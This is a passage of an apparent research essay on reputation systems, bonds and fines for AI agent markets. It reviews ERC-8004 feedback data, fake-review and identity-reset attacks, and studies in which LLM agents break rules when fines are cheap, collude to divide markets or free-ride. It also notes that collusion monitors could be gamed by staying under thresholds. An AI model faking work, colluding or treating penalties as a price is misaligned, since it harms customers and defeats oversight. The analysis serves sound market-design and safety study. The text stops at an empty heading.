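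These 10,000 agents had received 980 pieces of feedback from 197 addresses, and one address had written 65.8% of the feedback. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, analyzed the same data and found that the top five reviewers had written 92.4% of it. Only 18 of the 628 rated agents had more than one reviewer, so nearly every "average" was one reviewer's opinion. Liu cautions that such concentration doesn't prove bad intent. An address that openly posts hundreds of ratings may belong to a monitoring service, which would fit with "liveness" being a common tag.

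In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David looked at 34,019 Ethereum agents up to 9 June. About 95% had no reviewer, the same share that Xiong and colleagues' Ethereum data imply. Agents rarely rated each other, and most feedback came from ordinary accounts. OB-David took this as a sign that people still run the system, although software can also operate ordinary accounts. More active agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David thought this was probably because they had more chances to receive feedback.

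A commenter on the study suggested that agents may be evaluating one another off the ledger. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from posting feedback. On Base, a rating costs about a twentieth as much, and the registry has 40 times as many ratings. It still has about five times as many without everything Xiong and colleagues flagged. Lower fees may therefore have brought in additional honest feedback, but also a much larger amount of suspect feedback.

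### Raw feedback for others to filter

CryptoSlate describes ERC-8004 as a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can compute their own scores. The standard's designers never offered the plain average as a trustworthy score. Anyone who requests a summary from the contract has to list the reviewers to include, and according to the standard, unfiltered summaries are open to fake reviews. The infrastructure company Quicknode defends leaving the scoring to others, arguing that "there is no single policy that fits every use case". Its own explorer for the registries gives less weight to reviewers whose accounts have little history.

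Filtering reviews is a good answer to some of the criticism. Any sensible filter would throw out a rating of −155,000, and a law firm that counts only reviews from ten firms it knows would ignore those from forty invented ones. But most rated agents on Base and BNB Smart Chain may have no honest feedback left after filtering. Buyers also need some way to decide which reviewers to trust. The standard relies on other developers to build systems that rate reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues report that these do not exist yet.

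Buyers may also have to combine scores from several blockchains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking them, describes an agent with separate scores on three blockchains and nothing on the ledger to show that the scores belong to the same agent. Combining them wouldn't necessarily help. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found no correlation between the two scores.

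### Medians and proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, including a fixed scale for each tag, a median or trimmed average instead of the mean, and a limit on each reviewer's influence. (On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.) A median keeps a single absurd rating from distorting the score, but it is no better than the mean against ten inflated ones. If the summarising agent's ten honest ratings are all 80, ten more at 100 raise both the median and the mean to 90. The seller can get around a limit per reviewer by using ten accounts.

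They also want each rating to refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify, but the proofs of payment that reviewers already supply are not encouraging. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a declared proof, the same share as for ratings without one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the declarations are not evidence of payment, because anyone can type anything into the field. Yet they traced 669 of the 770 declared proofs to actual payments, all but one of which went into the escrow contract of a single marketplace. Either coordinated reviewers did pay, or the funder test is mistaking that marketplace's ordinary customers for coordinated reviewers. If coordinated reviewers did pay, checking the receipts would not have exposed them, because a seller who hires itself gets back everything except the fees.

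*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper written at Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, tries to make fake purchases expensive. Its method ignores reviews and uses only payment records, covering 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. Suppose the law firm already buys rulings from a court-records service. Anduin finds that service's other customers and looks at which sellers they pay. If many of them pay the same summariser, it gets a high rating.

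To fake the summariser's rating, its owner would have to create customers who buy from the court-records service. Ramji and colleagues prove that the rating cannot exceed the amount these fake customers spend on that service, however many there are. Their payments to the summariser cost the owner only transaction fees, but don't raise the limit.

Ramji and colleagues tested several rules on 813 buyers who went on to try an established seller they had never paid before. For each rule they measured how often it ranked the buyer's actual choice first, and the lowest cost of getting a fake seller to the top, or into the top ten, for all 813:

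| Ranking by | Buyer's choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Spending by customers in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of customers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Counting buyers looks safest only because a fake seller would have to overtake the most popular seller in the whole market. Anduin predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting customers in common does, but a fake seller would have to spend 23 times as much to reach first place under Anduin. The cost under Anduin is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in 90 days.

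An attacker could, however, target only the biggest spender, who had paid out $12,612, rather than all 813. Reaching first place for that buyer would cost $291. The attack would be a good investment if the buyer then ordered a $9,000 archive review and the attacker saved $8,000 by faking it. The attacker also receives whatever its fake customers buy, which may be something it needs, such as court rulings for a summariser.

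The guarantee holds only if the attacker owns none of the sellers that the buyer already pays. Once the law firm has bought one ten-cent summary from a seller the attacker owns, the fake customers can buy from that seller instead of the court-records service. The attacker would then be paying itself, and could promote its other agents for little more than fees.

Payments are also weak evidence of quality. In the data, 51% of buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them, and a single payment could come from a disappointed customer or from a satisfied one who had just one job. Anduin cannot help a buyer with no past purchases or recommend a seller with no customers yet.

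### Limiting the loss with AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues limit how much buyers can lose at any one time instead of trying to make scores reliable. AgentValve, their payment system, keeps a network of trust in which each link has a limit in money. It handles a payment as follows:

1. The buyer looks for one or more chains of links that lead to the seller and have enough unused trust to cover the price.
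2. The contract sends the money straight to the seller and reserves the same amount of trust along the chains.
3. If the buyer leaves positive or neutral feedback, the contract frees the reserved trust. Positive feedback also gives the buyer a direct link to the seller, or strengthens it, by the amount of the payment.
4. If the buyer leaves negative feedback, the contract permanently removes the reserved trust.

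Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to accounts that a fraudster runs. However many accounts he adds, every payment from an honest buyer uses part of that $20, so buyers can't have more than $20 at risk with him at any moment. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the amount at risk stayed the same. A rule that added up positive reviews would have authorized 10,000 times as much. The test held the trust from honest agents fixed, so it mainly confirms the proof.

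A new seller can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. A seller that paid $30 and then cheated one customer out of $30 would gain nothing, but honest newcomers must pay the fee too.

The main practical difficulty is that buyers often can't find a chain. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried to route payments of no more than about $12. AgentValve could authorize 13% of them under the tightest limits on the length and number of chains, and 50% under the loosest. For 44%, there was not enough trust between buyer and seller under any limits. AgentValve did much better on denser artificial networks, where it could authorize nearly every payment under the loosest limits. On the real network, where the median link was also worth about $12, a $9,000 archive review would have been impossible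 to authorize. Very small purchases have a different problem, because authorizing even the simplest payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, which could exceed the price of a ten-cent summary.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentValve caps the amount at risk at any one moment, but not total losses over time. A fraudster can raise his limit by first doing honest work and collecting positive feedback. If the law firm doesn't notice that the summaries are fake before the feedback deadline, the contract treats its silence as neutral and frees that trust to be used on the next victim. If the firm believes the summaries and leaves positive feedback, the seller's limit grows.

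A malicious buyer could also repeatedly reserve trust and withhold feedback until the deadline, blocking honest buyers who need the same links. Or it could destroy the trust along the chain by giving honest sellers unfair negative feedback. The damage it can do this way depends on how much it has paid honest sellers, but a refund returns the money without removing the trust that the payment created.

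### Simulated raters in Cairn

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, keep ratings but make each one count for less. In Cairn, their rating service, agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and afterwards rate it between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless). A full-weight rating of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the seller's good evidence, A, and 0.3 to its bad evidence, B. Cairn then calculates

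- an average, μ = (1 + A) / (2 + A + B)
- a confidence level, c = (A + B) / (A + B + 3)
- a score, cμ + (1 − c) / 2

A seller with no ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero. One rating of 0 lowers the average to 1/3, but the confidence is only 1/4, so the score falls only to 0.458. Ratings lose half their weight every three days so that the score can follow changes in the seller's service.

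Chard and colleagues simulated honest and dishonest agents that hired and rated one another, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For agents that made random mistakes, Cairn's scores differed from the true success rates by an average of only 0.017. Cairn also detected 95% of agents that worked well at first and later gave wrong answers. But when dishonest agents rated every honest one 0, Cairn worked reliably only while honest raters were in the majority. As the two sides approached equal numbers, it began to mark nearly all honest agents as bad. If Xiong and colleagues' flags are even roughly right, honest reviewers on Base are far from a majority.

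Cairn also worked badly when buyers followed its scores too strictly. When jobs were assigned at random, it identified persistent liars with a perfect F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines missed liars and false alarms). F1 fell to 0.07 when buyers hired only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and some minimum confidence, because they stopped hiring suspected liars and so produced no new evidence against them. As a compromise, giving more of the work to agents with higher scores brought F1 to 0.94, but some buyers then had to hire the liars.

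Because evidence fades rapidly, a seller can also recover from bad ratings by waiting, without changing its identity. A seller that has just received 20 ratings of 0 has a score of about 0.10. After two weeks without work, its score is back up to 0.47, almost that of a newcomer.

Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate almost 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had practically no correlation with the agents' karma, the site's measure of standing (r = 0.02). A second language model largely agreed with the first, though both could make the same mistakes. Commenting isn't paid work, but the result is a reason to doubt that popularity indicates quality, which Anduin assumes when it infers from a seller's customers that the seller is good.

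### Buying a good score

When an owner sells an ERC-8004 number, the feedback goes with it. In the Ethereum forum discussion, a participant who wrote a royalty standard for this type of token objected that ERC-8004 in effect rates an agent's prompts (its written instructions), which "don't guarantee the same outcome when purchased or traded".

Transfers are common. Liu counted 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents, most within a day and a half of launch. But many transfers are probably not sales. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new numbers and passed on nearly all of them to separate addresses, apparently to distribute them to users. These counts therefore don't establish a trade in good reputations.

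If such a trade developed, a score would become less informative even if every rating behind it was honest. The law firm can normally infer from a good score that the seller has done good work and has future business to lose. The second inference can still hold after a sale. If the summarising agent's score is worth $2,000 in future profit, a new owner who ruins it loses $2,000, just as the old owner would have. But the forty good reviews show only that the old owner was competent and didn't cheat when it had the chance, and the new owner may be running a cheaper model.

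The highest bidder for a reputation score could be the buyer most likely to abuse it. An honest buyer would pay at most $2,000 for the score. A fraudster who plans to save $8,000 by faking one $9,000 archive review could pay $3,000 for the score and still come out $5,000 ahead.

One argument for allowing owners to sell their agents is that an owner about to retire would otherwise have little reason to treat its last customers well. If it can sell the agent, it has a reason to avoid bad reviews that would lower the price. This works only if buyers can tell an earned score from a manufactured one, and scores are cheap to manufacture, since a hundred perfect ratings cost 27 cents at the median fee on Base.

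A marketplace could ignore feedback from before the latest transfer, which is public on the ledger. But that would remove most of the score's resale value, so a retiring owner would have little reason to keep up the quality of its work. It would also encourage sellers to hand over the private key instead of recording a transfer.

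## Abandoning a bad record and starting again

An agent's owner can sell a good record or abandon a bad one. Suppose twenty customers have complained that the summarising agent faked its work. Its principal can open a new account, register a new ERC-8004 number and offer the same service the same day. The new number has no complaints against it, though it also has no ratings.

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) noted that eBay users who changed their names kept their feedback, but could escape it by signing up again with a new email address. They also described a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When its members exposed her, she told new stories in other groups.

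### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

Free renaming also harms honest people, because nobody can tell a real newcomer from a returning cheat. Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each person's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
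| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can look up the history of every name. A fraction α of the players leaves after each round and the same number of new ones arrive, so the average stay is 1/α rounds.

If names are permanent, a mild rule keeps almost everyone honest. Players cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. A player who breaks the rule gains one unit now and loses two in the next round, after which the others cooperate with it again. If players can get new names for free, the rule fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer before anyone punishes it. Players could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence by anybody, but then one typing error or one malicious user would end cooperation for everyone.

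Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, newcomers put up with it, and everyone treats them well once they have a clean record. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again. If the average stay is ten rounds and mistakes are rare, veterans have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet for this to work. Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage in other ways. People trading cards for the game Magic online expected the trader without a reputation to send cards first, and new sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices. A new legal summariser might have to deliver its work before getting paid.

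Dues reduce the average payoff per round from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

The loss is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average and 14% if they stay for four, so it is greatest where sellers come and go quickly.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Unless veterans expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers, somebody will cheat and come back under a new name. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to take something from newcomers, since part of what newcomers lose goes to veterans. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

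### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

An entry fee makes newcomers pay their dues in money. The money isn't wasted, because somebody receives it, and nobody has to judge who misbehaved, as they would before confiscating a bond. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest people who are poor. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a given sum matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones, so a benefit worth 1 to a poor player is worth 100 to a rich one. Cheating once brings that benefit, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the rich. A poor player who stays for ten rounds gains at most 10, and won't pay 100 to join. Similarly, a fee large enough to deter someone from faking an archive review to save $8,000 would shut out anyone who wanted to sell ten-cent summaries.

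Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one such name for each market, without learning which name it is. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
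3. The applicant takes out the letter and shows it to other traders as proof.

A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same thing electronically. The intermediary could still guess who owns a name by seeing which one appears just after someone applies, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust them. In the model, this scheme restores almost full cooperation without dues or public real names. The scheme depends entirely on the intermediary's ability to recognise someone who applies twice.

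### Honest work or a fresh start

Friedman and Resnick's players can gain the same amount by cheating in every round, but a seller with a good record gets larger jobs and has more to steal. Gatta and colleagues build their model around this difference. The level of an agent's reputation, F, and its maturity, M (the amount of evidence behind it), both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent. In the simulations,

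v = √(F × M)

An agent with a perfect score attracts 20% of the maximum business at a maturity of 0.04 and 80% at a maturity of 0.64.

In each period, the agent chooses between two courses:

- It can work honestly and earn a fee f on every dollar it handles. It decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings, and bears the cost of keeping a bond locked up.
- It can take the money. It then keeps a share θ of what it handles, loses its bond, pays a cost κR to re-enter the market, and starts again with a low score and hardly any history. In the simulations, a new identity attracts 1% of the maximum business.

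The agent compares the value of each course of action, including all later income. It values a dollar in the next period at β dollars today, so a β close to 1 means it is patient.

Gatta and colleagues also consider an agent that cheats and keeps its name. This can be even better for the cheat than starting again, because one bad rating barely lowers the average of a long record. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 95 that robs one customer and receives a zero still averages 94.9. In the simulations, cheating was generally profitable in a wider range of situations when the agent could keep part of its old reputation than when it had to start again. A market can therefore deter theft better if proven theft erases an agent's record instead of being averaged in with its good reviews, even if the thief can then register again.

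### Why a better reputation can be more tempting

A better reputation gives an agent more future income to lose, but also more money to steal today. Which effect is stronger depends on the fee, the share it can steal and its patience. If reputations change very slowly and there is no bond, an extra dollar of business in every period is worth f/(1 − β) to an honest agent. A thief gets θ from it once. Temptation therefore grows with reputation if

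θ > f/(1 − β)

In the main simulation, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06 and β is 0.9. The extra dollar is worth 60 cents to an honest agent and 70 cents to a thief, so each improvement in reputation makes theft more attractive. Re-entry costs 5% of the maximum volume, which protects customers of small sellers. Under the slow-change formulas, cheating starts to pay once the agent attracts about 45% of the maximum volume. A more patient agent, with a β of 0.95, would value the honest income at $1.20 and would be less tempted to cheat as its reputation grew.

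Gatta and colleagues then required a bond equal to 30% of the business handled. Cheating was no longer profitable at any level of reputation, and a better reputation now reduced the agent's incentive to cheat. The range of reputations at which cheating was profitable also tended to be smaller when agents were more patient or the bond cost less to lock up. When new ratings changed reputations faster, the simple formulas became less accurate, and the temptation to cheat no longer rose steadily with reputation.

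Locking up more money in bonds for each dollar of business makes that business less profitable, so an honest agent has less reason to spend on the good work that would attract more of it. The model also predicts that effort increases with maturity but falls as the rating rises, because an agent near the top has little left to gain. Nobody has yet tested these theoretical results on data from an agent market.

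### The one-period bond threshold

Gatta and colleagues give a simple formula for a bond that removes the immediate gain from theft. Suppose the bond is a fraction k of the business the agent handles. In one period, theft brings in (θ − k)v − κR, while honest work brings in fv − akv before any spending on quality. Honest work is at least as profitable if

k ≥ (θ − f − κR/v)/(1 − a)

where

- θ is the share of the money handled that a thief can keep;
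- f is the honest fee, as a share of the same money;
- κR is the cost of re-entering the market after a theft;
- v is the largest volume of business an agent can attract;
- a is the cost of locking up one dollar of bond for one period.

If θ = 0.8, f = 0.05, κR = 0 and a = 0.04, the bond must be at least 0.75/0.96, or about 78% of the business handled. For an agent handling $10,000, that is $7,812.50. A thief would take $8,000 and lose the bond, for a net gain of $187.50. An honest agent would earn a $500 fee and pay $312.50 to keep the bond locked up, for the same net gain. The lockup cost is more than 60% of the honest agent's fee.

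The formula treats honest work and theft as equal at this point, although only the honest agent keeps its reputation. If β is 0.95, a steady $500 per period is worth $10,000 today. An established agent would then prefer honest work to stealing $8,000, even without a bond, if its prospects under a new name were worth less than $2,000.

Future income makes a large difference in the main simulation too. When a is 0.03, the one-period formula gives a bond of 61%, while the slow-change formulas, which include future income, give about 8%. But those formulas assume that reputations hardly change, so an agent that starts again stays at 1% of the maximum business practically forever. If it could rebuild its reputation in a few weeks, it would have much less to lose, and 8% would be far too low. The one-period figure is safer for markets where new sellers can establish themselves quickly.

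Both figures assume that every theft costs the agent its whole bond. If the market confiscated the bond after only half of all thefts, the example with a 78% bond would require 163%, or $16,300 for an agent handling $10,000. The model also leaves out wrongful slashing and the fake feedback described in the previous section, and fake feedback could let an agent with a new identity gain a reputation quickly. Because the model counts an agent that does poor work as honest, a bond that deters theft in the model may do nothing to prevent carelessly written summaries.

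### Non-transferable identities

When an owner sells an agent by transferring its ERC-8004 identity, the contract clears the payment address but keeps the ratings, according to Xiong and colleagues. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, a draft standard, an owner could instead bind the agent to another token, such as a collectible character, and sell that token. The buyer would then control the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record would stay the same. A marketplace that discounted old ratings after a sale would have to track the token's owner as well.

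*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, the proposal for combining scores from several blockchains, uses identities that cannot be transferred. Penalties stay on an agent's record even if its owner disconnects the blockchain where the offence took place. The proposer accepts that owners therefore cannot resell an identity or hand over control by transferring it. An honest firm that sold its whole business would have to leave its agent's record behind. Linking the records also reduces the owner's privacy somewhat, since anyone can see that agents on different blockchains belong together.

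A buyer can still get around the ban on transferring names by acquiring the private key. More importantly, the ban doesn't stop an owner from registering a new name. *TAP* scores agents out of 10,000. An agent with 1,024 perfect ratings, all on one blockchain, scores 7,500, while one with a single perfect rating scores 4,000. If the established agent is penalized 4,000 points, it falls to 3,500, and its owner would do better to open a new account and get one perfect rating. A score penalty can't be effective if it leaves the offender worse off than a newcomer.

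### Proof of personhood

To make a fresh start difficult, a system must limit how many names one party can get. Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system, ideally without revealing who they are. For example, organisers could hold gatherings in many cities at the same moment and give each attendee one token, since nobody can be in two places at once. This requires no identity documents, but it excludes people who can't travel or take the time off.

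Worldcoin, now called World, scans people's irises instead. Its users have to trust the scanner with a part of their body they can't change if something goes wrong. In 2023, authorities in Kenya ordered the project to stop scanning people, and Spanish authorities did the same in 2024.

A credential can also prove that a person was present without proving that they still control the account. In 2023, news reports described buyers in China paying as little as $30 for accounts that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya had verified with their irises. If such accounts are easy to buy, requiring a credential adds only about $30 to the cost of a fresh start. That might deter someone from faking a batch of ten-cent summaries, but it would hardly matter to someone who stands to gain $8,000.

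For agents, the credential would have to cover the principal, since one person can legitimately run a hundred agents. Those agents would then share one record, so a prompt injection that hijacked one could damage the reputation of the other ninety-nine. The market could limit this harm by making penalties temporary. In Friedman and Resnick's model with permanent names, one round of punishment is enough because the offender cannot escape it.

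### Verified principals

A market could also verify who each principal is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified human principal, so that others can see which agents have the same one. In its example of a fake reputation, buyers can disregard forty glowing reviews if they all come from one principal's agents. The market could use the same link to apply a penalty to a replacement agent. If it also kept the principal's legal name, a cheated customer might be able to sue for more than the bond.

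The report notes that the usual checks are hard to scale because they rely on state documents, or on phone numbers and credit cards that required an identity check to obtain, and that they shut out people who lack these documents. Buyers may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. For example, a law firm might not want a seller to know that it is researching a particular group of rulings. A market could give each principal a pseudonym and let only a court or an arbitrator obtain the real name, but whoever kept the list of names would have to protect it.

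A market that verifies principals might need fewer checks than there are agents. Liu found that only 394 accounts owned the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, and the ten largest owners held 51% of those agents. An account isn't necessarily one person, so this is only a rough guide to the number of checks.

Verified people can sell or rent out their accounts. In Britain, food-delivery riders have rented their accounts to people who had no right to work there, which led Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats to add checks. Those companies can ask a rider for a photograph during a shift, but a photograph of an agent's principal wouldn't establish who wrote the agent's current instructions. A principal could also get a company verified, close it after a fraud and set up another, unless the market checked who owned each company.

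### Limits that grow with a seller's record

A market that cannot verify anyone can restrict what new accounts are allowed to do. Suppose new sellers may take only one job worth up to $30, and the limit rises every two weeks until it reaches $9,000. Sellers take one job of the maximum size in each period and make a profit of one-ninth of its price, which is $1,000 on a $9,000 archive review. A seller that fakes a review saves $8,000, but the market always catches it and it has to start again at $30. Two rates of growth give very different results:

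| Growth every two weeks | Time to reach $9,000 | Profit lost on the way | Gain from one faked review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 weeks | $7,297 | $703 |
| 50% | 30 weeks | $12,087 | −$4,087 |

The slower schedule deters the fraud, but every honest newcomer also loses the same $12,087. This loss is an inefficient form of dues. Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers on small stakes wastes more than having them transfer something to veterans, because newcomers miss out on larger jobs they could have done. The market could let newcomers skip the wait by posting a bond, which would help those with enough money.

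Growing limits require no names or documents, so owners give up little privacy. Their main weakness is that a fraudster can prepare several accounts in parallel. If a second account has already reached $9,000 when the market catches the first, the fraudster can switch to it without waiting. A limit that depended only on an account's age would be especially easy to defeat, since registering spare identities early takes little effort. Xiong and colleagues found that owners had registered 48% of Ethereum's agents in batches, with up to 182 in a single transaction. Many of these may be harmless placeholders, but they would age at the same rate as working agents.

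Limits based on completed jobs are better, provided the seller can't hire itself. Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve and Ramji and colleagues' Anduin both restrict what a seller can gain by hiring itself. Either would force a fraudster to do some real business with each spare account before the account was useful, though he could keep the profits and still use the account for a theft later.

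## What a penalty can do when the offender is an AI agent

If a contract confiscates the summarising agent's $14,000 bond, the agent's principal loses the money. The agent will handle the next archive review the same way unless somebody changes its model or instructions. In Becker's theory, the offender who decides to cheat also bears the loss, but with agents, software makes many of the decisions while a person or firm bears the loss.

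The loss can still affect what the agent does. The principal can choose a better model, supervise the agent more closely or stop cheating. The principal can also tell the agent about the penalty so that the agent takes it into account. Or a developer can train the model on past penalties, which should make the penalized behavior less likely.

### How principals respond

Suppose a seller loses its $14,000 bond on 5% of jobs with its current model, and a more careful model would cut that to 1%. Switching would save the seller an average of $560 per job, so it would pay up to that much for the better model or for someone to check the work. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues similarly that legal liability gives companies a financial reason to test for risks and build protections before release. But liability can fall on the company that built the model, whereas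 a bond takes money from the seller, who may only be renting the model and usually can't fix it.

Compliance can vary widely between models. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models play a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat system. The assistant's instructions included a state regulation that favored suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. Each model faced every combination of wording and fine 25 times. The least compliant model chose a certified supplier 43.5% of the time and the most compliant 89.5%.

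Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how the models were trained predicted which models would comply. A principal with a bond at stake would therefore have to test candidate models on the kind of work it wants done.

### Telling the agent about the fine

Okamoto and colleagues also varied what they told the models about enforcement. Obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400. One version set a small fine, also $2,400, and described an audit as unlikely, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Another set a large fine of $7,200 with a likely audit, which made obeying cheaper as long as the chance of a fine was above one-third.

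When the regulation was worded as a requirement and the instructions mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Its compliance fell to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Five other models stayed at 100%, which doesn't fit the paper's broader claim that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in every model. Under a softer wording, though, the small fine reduced compliance from 60% to 8% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5.

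Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A small bond could have the same effect on some agents. An agent told that faking the archive review carries a 10% chance of losing $14,000 could calculate that faking costs $1,400 on average and saves $8,000. The principal could leave the figures out of the agent's instructions, as Okamoto and colleagues recommend for such models, but then the size of the bond can't influence the agent.

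When the instructions added that another company had been fined, compliance under a small fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. A public record of slashings might therefore influence some agents at little cost, if their principals let them read it.

In these tests the company pays the fine, whereas *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) examines a threat to the agent itself. Agents doing audit work received messages pressing them to change an estimate, and in some of these a finance chief hinted at consequences for the agent's employment. Agents running on closed models nearly always called the hint a threat and usually reported it to someone more senior. The hint did not make agents more likely to comply in any setting. An auditor should respond this way, but it also means that an agent can recognise a threat without trying to avoid the threatened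 consequence.

### Fines in simulated markets

The largest of these experiments on fines is about collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two AI-run firms in a simulated market for two products. Each round, the firms decided how much of each product to make. They couldn't talk to each other, but each could specialise in one product and leave the other to its rival, which would give each firm a near-monopoly.

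The researchers compared a market without rules, one in which the firms' instructions prohibited collusion, and one with fines. In the third, an ordinary program watched the firms' output for signs of market division. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a firm. Every round, both firms read a notice giving their status, the penalties and how to return to good standing. Each condition had 90 runs, with three models in six pairings:

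| | No rules | Written ban | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Fines reduced collusion in all six pairings, while the written ban made GPT-5 Mini collude more. But the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines across 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat alone seldom deterred both firms, and much of the improvement probably came after they were caught. The notices also included instructions for recovering, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing money from that of clearer instructions. The program also monitored market concentration and specialisation, the same measures that determined the collusion score, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would have looked competitive.

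Written bans sometimes work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices in several simulated markets.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested a fine that the agents didn't know about. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, scored on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With instructions that stressed protecting profits, the agents averaged 0.569. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.242. The hidden fine, which grew the longer a firm overcharged, lowered it to 0.080. The agents saw only that their profits were smaller, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had worked out why.

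An agent can thus respond to a penalty without warning or training, provided it can see its past results. Garra's agents could see 100 rounds of history, and the penalty rose and fell smoothly with their prices. A seller's agent that loses its bond once in a hundred jobs would have much less to learn from. Garra also ran each condition only seven times, on one model.

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), fines made little difference. A "Warden", a copy of the small DeepSeek model that ran the firms, set the fines. Collusion, measured on a similar profit-based scale, fell only from 0.442 to 0.393, a change well within the margin of error. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, far below those in *Institutional AI*. But Garra's penalties also averaged less than 5% of profit by the end, once prices had come down. The more important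 difference may be that both successful systems used fixed rules to link the penalty to the conduct.

### When agents have to pay to punish

Markets without a central enforcer depend on participants who will spend their own money to punish others. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with groups of seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group.

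If all seven are in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it gains about 15.4 by withholding all 20. Agents could also choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token either to take three from another member or to give another member one. Six tokens spent on punishing a free-rider would therefore take 18 from it, more than it gained by withholding.

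| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (earlier study) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama was as generous as the humans but hardly punished anyone, so the results don't show that punishment kept it generous. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time and usually chose the group where nobody could punish it. The claim in the paper's title that reasoning models become free-riders fits the o1 models best, since two of the three o3-mini versions rarely or never contributed that little.

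Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Giving people a chance to punish increases their cooperation, but it did not increase the models' cooperation at any size.

If a market leaves policing to its agents, few of them may therefore punish anyone, and those with the most to hide may move to a market without sanctions.

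### Training on penalties

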